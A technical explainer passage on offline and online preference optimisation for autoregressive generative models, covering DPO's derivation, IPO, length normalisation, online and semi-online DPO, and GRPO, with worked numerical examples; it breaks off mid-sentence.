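# Offline and Online Preference Optimisation for Autoregressive Generative Models

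## What are offline and online preference optimisation?

Preference optimisation is a stage in training generative models that can already produce plausible outputs. It takes two or more outputs for the same input and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Developers use it to make chat assistants more helpful and better at mathematics, and researchers have applied it to models that generate images and 3D shapes.

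Offline methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons between outputs, all generated and labelled before training starts. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that trains the model directly on pairs of outputs. Online methods generate and score new outputs during training. Offline methods are simpler and need less compute because they skip this step, and much of the research on the subject examines what, if anything, they lose by doing so.

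### Text, images and meshes as token sequences

The models that concern us here are autoregressive. They produce their output one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and in a language model it is usually a word or a piece of one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, write the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its tokens:

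$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy, which is the model in training viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Preference losses use these probabilities. The formula does not depend on what the tokens represent, so a loss designed for text will also run on any other output represented as a token sequence.

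Images have no natural vocabulary, so a separate network, a quantised autoencoder, has to supply one. In *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe how this works in LlamaGen, their family of image generators. An encoder shrinks the picture to a grid of vectors, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. A quantiser replaces each vector with the index of its nearest neighbour in a learned list of 16,384 entries, the codebook. The grid is then read row by row as a sequence of integers. A picture 384 pixels square becomes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. A transformer learns to predict these tokens as it would predict words, and a decoder turns the predicted tokens back into pixels.

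The swap loses some detail. On a standard measure of reconstruction error (lower is better), Sun and colleagues' tokeniser scored 2.19 with 256 tokens per image and 0.94 with 576. Preference training normally changes only the transformer, so it cannot restore detail that the decoder cannot produce. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same resolution and codebook size, but feeds the image tokens to an ordinary language model that also handles text. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) still uses the standard sequence of tokeniser, generator and decoder.

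A 3D mesh is a surface made of flat faces, usually triangles, whose corners are points in space. *MeshWeaver* (2026) describes the simplest way to turn a mesh into tokens, which is to round every coordinate to one of 128 positions along its axis, sort the corners and faces, and list the coordinates in sequence. Each triangle takes nine tokens, since it has three corners with three coordinates each. The coordinates are rounded because autoregressive models usually sample from a finite set of values. A mesh also has no natural beginning, and *Meshtron* (2024) notes that the model needs a consistent ordering convention, which the sorting provides.

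The drawback of this scheme is that it produces long sequences, so a mesh of 1,000 triangles takes 9,000 tokens. *EdgeRunner* (2024) moves from each triangle to a neighbour that shares an edge with it, so most steps add one new corner instead of three. This reduces the length to four or five tokens per triangle. According to *MeshWeaver*, later schemes of this kind have reached about 22% of the naive length.

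Unlike autoregressive models, diffusion and flow models refine the whole output together over multiple denoising steps. They therefore have no product of token probabilities to use in a preference loss, and need an adapted loss. For this reason, *PostMesh* (2026), which trains a flow-based mesh generator, uses a variant of the Diffusion-DPO loss.

### From pretraining to preferences

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict tokens over a very large dataset. The data contain both good and bad examples, and the model learns from both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

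Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It trains the model to assign higher probability to example responses. Someone has to write those examples, and Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. Preference optimisation uses such judgements. Its basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

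The label can come from a model or a program instead of a person. A reward model is trained to give each response a numerical score. A judge is a language model that picks the better of two responses. A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model for everyday requests from ChatGPT conversations, which have no single right answer. For mathematics problems, it uses a verifier that compares the final answer with a known one and accepts equivalent forms, such as 1/2 for 2/4.

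Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used Google's PaLM 2-L as a judge. They showed it each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affects its choice. On three tasks, its choices matched human labels between 69% and 73% of the time, though people also disagree with one another about such pairs.

### How comparisons become scores

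Most methods need a way to get from "people preferred a to b" to a statement about how good a and b are. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose response a has a score of 2 and response b a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will choose a about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same result as 2 and 1.

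Training a reward model reverses this process by searching for scores that make the recorded choices likely. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose a and 1.31 if the annotator chose b, so an unlikely label changes the scores more than a likely one.

Assuming a single hidden score rules out circular preferences, where a usually beats b, b beats c and c beats a. It also treats annotators with different tastes as one average annotator. DPO uses the same model of preferences, although it never trains a separate scorer.

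### Why training limits drift

A reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores are only trustworthy for responses that resemble them. Training the policy for reward alone would soon carry it beyond that range. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

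The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the model, usually frozen. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the policy that SFT produces. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

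KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses drawn from the policy, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, each with a probability of 50% under the reference policy. If training moves the policy to 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. Real prompts have too many possible responses to list, so practitioners estimate the divergence from samples.

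In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat KL divergence as a training budget and plot quality against it. They measure quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. The judge was a "golden" preference model, treated as the ground truth. The policy trained on a proxy for it, which was a learned preference model online and a fixed dataset offline. On all four datasets, the win rate first rose and then fell as the divergence increased, in both offline and online training.

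The fall is caused by reward over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps improving on the training signal while getting worse at what the signal was meant to measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Using a fixed dataset does not prevent this, because the dataset is also only a proxy for what people want.

### Fixed or refreshed, and who wrote the data

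Guo and colleagues distinguish "offline" from "off-policy", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Training is offline if it uses a fixed set of responses and labels collected beforehand, and online if new ones arrive as the policy changes. A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the current version of the policy being trained, and off-policy if it came from any other model, including an earlier version of that policy.

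| Where the pairs come from | Fixed or refreshed | At the first training step | At later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set that the starting model wrote | Offline | On-policy | Off-policy, increasingly so |
| A fixed set that another model wrote | Offline | Off-policy | Off-policy |
| New pairs from the current policy | Online | On-policy | On-policy |
| New pairs from a copy a few steps old | Online | On-policy | Slightly off-policy |

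The top row is the confusing one. The starting model's own responses match the policy perfectly until the first update, after which the policy changes but the data stay fixed. One update makes very little difference, but the mismatch builds up over the run. Guo and colleagues call this the gradual distribution shift, as distinct from the initial shift that exists when another model wrote the pairs.

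DPO belongs in both of the offline rows. The recipe in Rafailov and colleagues' paper samples responses from the reference policy, which is also where training starts. But they add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from other models. An experiment on "offline DPO" may therefore be testing the effect of a fixed dataset, of responses from another model, or of both, and one has to check which. The survey by Zhao and colleagues sorts methods by who produced the data and mentions the offline/online distinction only as background.

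The choice of loss is also separate from the choice between offline and online training. Tang and colleagues ran the same loss offline and online, changing only the source of the responses, and Guo and colleagues turned DPO and two similar losses into online methods. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) attribute much of practitioners' confusion to the open questions of whether they need reinforcement learning and whether they should collect data from the model they are training.

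Online training also does not always involve new human judgement. Tajwar and colleagues point out that the policy commonly writes new responses, which are then scored by a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons. All the information about human preferences then comes from that old dataset, which an offline method could have used directly. This is why Tang and colleagues did not assume that online methods would do better. A language model trained against a frozen reward model receives only predicted scores, unlike an agent playing a game, which keeps receiving its true score.

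### A short history

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came before DPO. Researchers developed the idea of learning from preferences on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to outperform SFT at following instructions. They trained a reward model on human comparisons and then optimised the policy against it online with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO appeared in May 2023 and removed both the separate reward model and the need for sampling from the policy during training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that people took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work.

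A dispute over sampling began in 2024. In February, Guo and colleagues reported that online versions of DPO and related methods beat the offline ones. In April, Tajwar and colleagues also found that on-policy sampling helped, but mainly when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. In May, Tang and colleagues asked, "Is online RL necessary for AI alignment?" In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues tested an intermediate method, which updated the copy of the model that generates responses only every so many steps, and found that it did about as well as fully online training.

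Mesh generation has gone through a similar sequence. *DeepMesh* (Zhao, Ye et al., 2025) applied DPO to mesh tokens, using preference pairs chosen by combining human evaluation with geometric measurements. *Mesh-Pro* (2026) then faulted offline DPO for slow training and poor generalisation, and moved to an online method. Language model developers still use DPO. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models that used it, but sees it as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

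## How does direct preference optimisation learn from a fixed set of pairs?

DPO has the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, which searches for the best policy by repeatedly sampling responses and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known equation that gives the best policy under this objective for each reward function. They rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the policy, so the usual loss for training a reward model can train the policy instead.

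### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose the reward $r(x,y)$ is already known. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so it fits inside the same average as the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

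$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{w(x,y)} \right], \qquad w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and $w$. The only obstacle is that $w$ does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that, and only adds a term to the objective that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

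$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a prompt has two possible responses, each with a reference probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the better one ends up with 73% at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

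The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. For an image of 576 tokens drawn from a codebook of 16,384 entries, the number of terms has more than 2,400 digits.

### From the policy to a loss

Solving the same equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a prediction about human choices that involves nothing but two policies. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum and make the recorded choices as likely as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected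 one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r) \big) \Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The term $\hat r(x,y)$ is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference policy. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

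This form of the reward can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Adding the same amount to every response's score for a given prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among rewards that differ only by such shifts, exactly one has this form. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

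### A worked example

Language models report log-probabilities, because the probability of any particular long response is tiny. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair whose log-probabilities change as follows during training:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −50 | −52 |
| Log-probability under the current policy | −48 | −55 |
| Change (the log-ratio) | +2 | −3 |
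| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. Before the first update, the two policies were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

The gradient of the loss shows what the next update will do:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\, (g_c - g_r) \Big]$$

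where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities under the current policy. The bracket on the right pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard to push. Here it is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.378$. It was 0.5 at the start, it would be 0.622 if the margin were −0.5, and it falls to 0.047 once the margin reaches 3. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly therefore get the largest updates. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler method without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

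In the DPO loss, $\beta$ determines how far the log-ratios must move to produce a given margin, and there is no separate KL term. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer one response to another. The loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of 1, which requires a log-ratio difference of 10 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 1 when $\beta = 1$. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Lambert points out that the dataset and $\beta$ together determine the solution DPO reaches, whereas online reinforcement learning applies a KL penalty to each newly sampled response.

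### When DPO matches reward-based training

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, under conditions that real training meets only in part.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite reward function fits those preferences best. If the model is wrong, though, its error affects both methods.

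The Bradley-Terry model can fail even when preferences are not circular. Suppose 73% of people prefer a to b, and 73% prefer b to c. The scores must then differ by 1 at each step, so 88% should prefer a to c. If the real figure is also 73%, the majority still ranks a above b and b above c, but no set of scores fits all three figures. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this mismatch by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses. These sums are all zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. Using a bigger network or collecting more comparisons does not reduce the mismatch.

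Another condition is that the model can represent the best policy. The derivation optimises over all possible probability distributions, but a real network can produce only some of them. In the analysis in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If the network cannot represent the true reward, the policy DPO learns can therefore depend on which comparisons were collected.

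Finally, DPO needs enough data. Wills and colleagues' upper bound on DPO's excess loss adds together errors from finite samples, limited network capacity and preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Enlarging the network reduces the capacity error but can increase the sampling error. They derive these bounds for simple feed-forward networks, so they are more useful for separating the causes of error than for predicting its size in a large language model.

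Two methods with the same optimum may also differ in how close they get to it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier. PPO evidently stopped short of an optimum it should have been able to reach.

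### What the pairs leave undetermined

Real datasets compare only a few of the possible responses to each prompt. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses and a reference policy that gives them equal probability, where the data include comparisons of only the first two. Suppose the loss is lowest when the first is three times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 50%, 17% and 33% meet that condition, but so do 3%, 1% and 96%. The loss is the same in both cases, although the second policy nearly always produces a response that nobody has judged.

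An explicit KL penalty would favour the first policy, which is much closer to the reference, but DPO only constrains the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same point about real datasets, which almost never contain enough comparisons to single out one policy. Training then finds one of the equally good policies, depending on the starting point, the optimiser and how the network generalises from one response to another.

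For the same reason, a low loss does not guarantee that the chosen response has become likely. In the worked example, the loss would still be 0.474 if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 3 and that of the rejected one by 8, a pattern known as likelihood displacement. The chosen response can also remain less likely than the rejected one. If the reference log-probabilities were −60 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one, a policy that assigned them −57 and −52 would again have a margin of 0.5, but the rejected response would still be about 150 times as likely. Wills and colleagues prove that a low enough DPO loss makes the policy favour preferred responses more than the reference did, but this does not guarantee that its outputs are good.

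### IPO: a target for the margin

The protection that $\beta$ offers depends on annotators disagreeing. If everyone prefers a to b, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. The best policy then gives b a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that small samples can create this problem even when opinion is divided. If 80% of people prefer a, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a single annotator's choice can never show any disagreement.

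They trace the problem to what RLHF and DPO implicitly maximise, which is the log-odds of being preferred. Log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty, so going from 99% to 99.9% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1. It leads to a squared loss:

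$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2 \right]$$

The IPO loss sets a target for each pair's log-ratio difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, which is the difference in the worked example. IPO would therefore leave this difference unchanged, and would reduce it if it grew to 8. DPO would still increase the difference at 5, with a weight of 0.378.

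Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on a toy problem with three responses and one recorded comparison for each pair. One response beat both others. DPO moved all the probability onto that response at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the regularisation was strong. Each policy was a table of three numbers trained for 18,000 steps, and training of a language model would normally stop long before the policy became so extreme. RLHF also has some accidental protection, because its reward model rarely fits the data perfectly, which would require infinite scores when the labels are unanimous. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

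IPO's drawback is that it sets the same target for every recorded comparison. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the resulting signal as too strong for nearly tied pairs and too weak for pairs with an obvious winner. Repeated labels reduce this problem because opposing targets for the same pair are averaged. If annotators split 80 to 20, the average target is a difference of 3, while a pair with only one label keeps the full target of 5.

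Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for their main comparison of online and offline training. Their formula has $\beta/2$ as the target instead of $1/(2\beta)$, so their values of $\beta$ are not comparable with those here.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that a broad family of DPO-like methods, including DPO and IPO, shares a limitation. If the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, then under mild assumptions, minimising any of these losses cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without moving it away from the ideal on the good ones. Both DPO and IPO start at a log-ratio difference of zero, and with almost any set of labels, moving away from zero lowers the loss. The theorem does not establish how large the damage is. The KL-penalised objective behind RLHF has a similar property, since its optimum reweights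 the reference on every prompt where responses have different rewards.

### Correcting for length

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so long responses tend to have larger ones. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02, a response of 100 tokens gains 2 and one of 400 tokens gains 8. When the two responses in a pair differ in length, part of the margin then reflects length instead of quality, as *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, explains. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, written $|y|$:

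$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

Values of $\beta$ look much larger in this version. If both responses in the worked example had 50 tokens, the average log-ratios would be 0.04 and −0.06, and the same margin of 0.5 would require $\beta = 5$. For responses of 500 tokens, $\beta = 5$ corresponds to 0.01 in the original loss.

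*Tulu 3* (2024) compares three losses on the same preference data: standard DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO, which uses no reference policy. Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting model overall. The comparison covered a single dataset and an early version of the model, but *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Limite 1B* later used the normalised loss too, both with $\beta = 5$. Normalising by length loosens the link to the theory, because the reward in the derivation is the sum over tokens, not the average.

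### Rankings of more than two responses

Sometimes the label is a ranking of several responses. One option is to split it into pairs. For the film review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and made all six possible pairs from each set. The alternative is to use the ranking whole, with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

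$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}} \right]$$

$Z(x)$ cancels here too, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction equally. With two responses, the formula reduces to the ordinary DPO loss. With three responses whose implicit rewards are 1, 0 and −1, the first choice has a probability of 0.665 and the second 0.731, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.72. An untrained policy gives each of the six possible orders an equal probability, so its loss is 1.79. Researchers have since adapted ranking losses to mesh generation.

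### The offline procedure

The first steps in an offline run are to choose a reference policy, usually the SFT model, and collect responses. If the responses come from a public dataset and the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data.

People, a reward model or a verifier then label the responses. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues pair the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. For mathematics, they pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one.

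Researchers then have to discard some of the data. A mathematics problem yields no pair if the model's answers are all correct or all incorrect, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the problems in each batch for this reason. Researchers also commonly filter pairs by length. For one experiment, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) kept only pairs in which both sequences were shorter than 2,048 tokens, and sampled 24,000 of them for training and 2,400 for validation.

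Because the responses and the reference policy are fixed, the reference log-probabilities do not change during training. The same researchers computed them once for every pair before the first update, so they did not need to keep a second model in memory during training. This is not possible in online training, because the responses do not exist before training starts.

Training resembles SFT. For each pair, the model processes both responses and adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens. The code then looks up the two stored reference values, computes the loss and updates the model. Because the responses already exist, the model can process all their tokens in parallel instead of generating them one by one. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs and raised the learning rate gradually to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps.

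The main remaining decision is when to stop training. The Olmo 3 developers used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs per model. They found that performance improved up to a point, which varied by task, and then got worse with further training, so they tried several learning rates and dataset sizes while keeping the other settings fixed.

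## How is preference data generated during training?

Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO, but it collects the preference pairs while training is under way.

### The online DPO loop

Guo and colleagues' early version of online DPO used a language model as the judge. In general, one training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a fixed list.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
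3. Score the responses, or have a judge compare them.
4. Form preference pairs, and drop any prompt that yields none.
5. Compute the DPO loss on the pairs and update the policy.
6. Copy the new weights to the model that generates responses, and start again.

Only the prompts exist before training starts. Guo and colleagues took their prompts from existing preference datasets, ignored the responses in those datasets, and sampled two new responses per prompt, in batches of 128.

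The policy's parameters now affect both the probabilities inside the loss, as they do offline, and which responses the model samples. An exact gradient would account for both effects. Guo and colleagues ignore the second and treat the sampled responses and their labels as fixed data, so step 5 is the same calculation as in offline training.

### Who scores the responses

People could do the scoring, but training would have to wait for them at every step. Guo and colleagues plot runs of about 12,000 steps, or roughly 1.5 million comparisons at 128 pairs per step. They considered human labels far too expensive for this.

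A reward model is the usual substitute, but the policy gradually drifts away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Guo and colleagues give this as a reason to use a judge instead, although a judge is also a fixed model and may be just as unreliable on unfamiliar text. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept training the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, with 10% of the older data mixed in.

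Judges are easier to redirect than reward models because they need only a new instruction. When Guo and colleagues instructed their judge to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, while its quality stayed above that of the SFT model. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues against limiting the judge to a choice between two responses and uses its numerical rewards instead.

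A verifier applies the same rule to every response, however unusual, but the check itself can go wrong. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* that code may fail a check because of a missing software dependency or an unavailable service rather than a wrong answer. They describe a system that excludes such cases from training.

### From scores to pairs

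A preference pair needs two responses with different scores, so it helps to sample more than two responses per prompt. If the policy solves a mathematics problem 90% of the time, two responses will be both right or both wrong 82% of the time, while eight responses will be all right or all wrong only 43% of the time.

Lanchantin and colleagues skip prompts whose responses all get the same score, which wastes the compute used to generate those responses. Zhang and colleagues' method, GRESO, tries to avoid this by using each prompt's past rewards to predict which prompts will produce identical scores, and skipping those before generating anything. It still tries some of them occasionally, because the policy may have learned to solve problems that were too hard for it earlier.

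A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so almost every prompt yields a pair, even when the responses are about equally good and the label is mostly noise. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as Lanchantin and colleagues do for chat, makes noisy labels less likely because it gives the widest score gap, but it leaves the responses in between unused.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether using more of the responses would help. Their GroupDPO loss pairs every correct answer to a mathematics problem with every incorrect one and averages the DPO loss over the pairs. Training with it worked about as well as training on a single random pair.

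### How often to update the generator

Step 6 of the loop copies the new weights to the generator after every update, but the copying can be less frequent. Lanchantin and colleagues define $s$ as the number of training steps between copies. Training is fully online when $s = 1$. With $s = \infty$, the starting model writes all the responses, so training is offline. Anything in between is semi-online, and they tried values of 5, 10 and 100.

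If the policy is copied to the generator every $s = 10$ updates, the first batch after a copy comes from the current policy, and the tenth comes from a version nine updates old. Raising $s$ saves time because the generator can work on all $s$ batches in parallel without waiting for the trainer, though the model still has to write the same number of responses.

Iterative DPO is an older, coarser version of semi-online training. It generates a whole dataset, trains on all of it, then uses the resulting model to generate the next one. It differs from semi-online training mainly in updating the generating model less often. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so a full pass took about 32 steps, and $s = 32$ would have amounted to one new dataset per pass.

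Researchers use these names inconsistently. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse an algorithm they call online DPO, which collects a large batch of pairs and minimises the loss on that batch before collecting another. They note that such methods are, strictly speaking, only partially online. *Humanline* (2025) also runs its "online DPO" in rounds. A result for online DPO may therefore come from a model that generated new data at every step or only a few times.

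### A frozen or moving reference

The reference policy can stay frozen throughout, as in Guo and colleagues' method, or change along with the generator. *Humanline* does the latter, loading both the policy and the reference from the latest checkpoint at the start of each round.

A moving reference weakens the limit on drift. If each round reaches the best policy for its own reference, the formula from the previous section applies again each time, and after $k$ rounds

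$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the policy that a frozen reference would give with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. In the previous section's example of two equally likely responses, with $\beta = 1$, the probability of the better one would rise from 73% after one round to 88% after two and 95% after three. With a frozen reference, it would stay at 73%.

In the extreme case, the reference is reset to the current policy before every step. Every margin is then zero, so every pair gets the same weight of 0.5, and nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards where it started.

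On mathematics, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found that a frozen reference was not the safer choice. Online DPO with a frozen reference was more likely to collapse into very short responses, and its reward on held-out problems fell. They updated the reference along with the generator for mathematics and kept it frozen for chat. The right choice seems to depend on the task, and they do not offer a general rule.

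### GRPO: learning from a whole group

DPO reduces scores to a winner and a loser. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, uses the scores themselves. They designed it as a cheaper form of PPO. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and then reinforces responses that do better than predicted. GRPO replaces this network with the average reward of a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus that average:

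$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times, and a verifier gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the correct answers have advantages of +0.5 and the incorrect ones −0.5. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The group would also yield no pair for DPO.

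Lanchantin and colleagues use this version. The original, from Shao and colleagues, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1 and −1. The division matters more when the rewards are close together. Reward model scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 give advantages of only ±0.05 without the division but ±1 with it, so a group with nearly tied scores counts as much as one with clear differences.

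The policy is then trained to maximise

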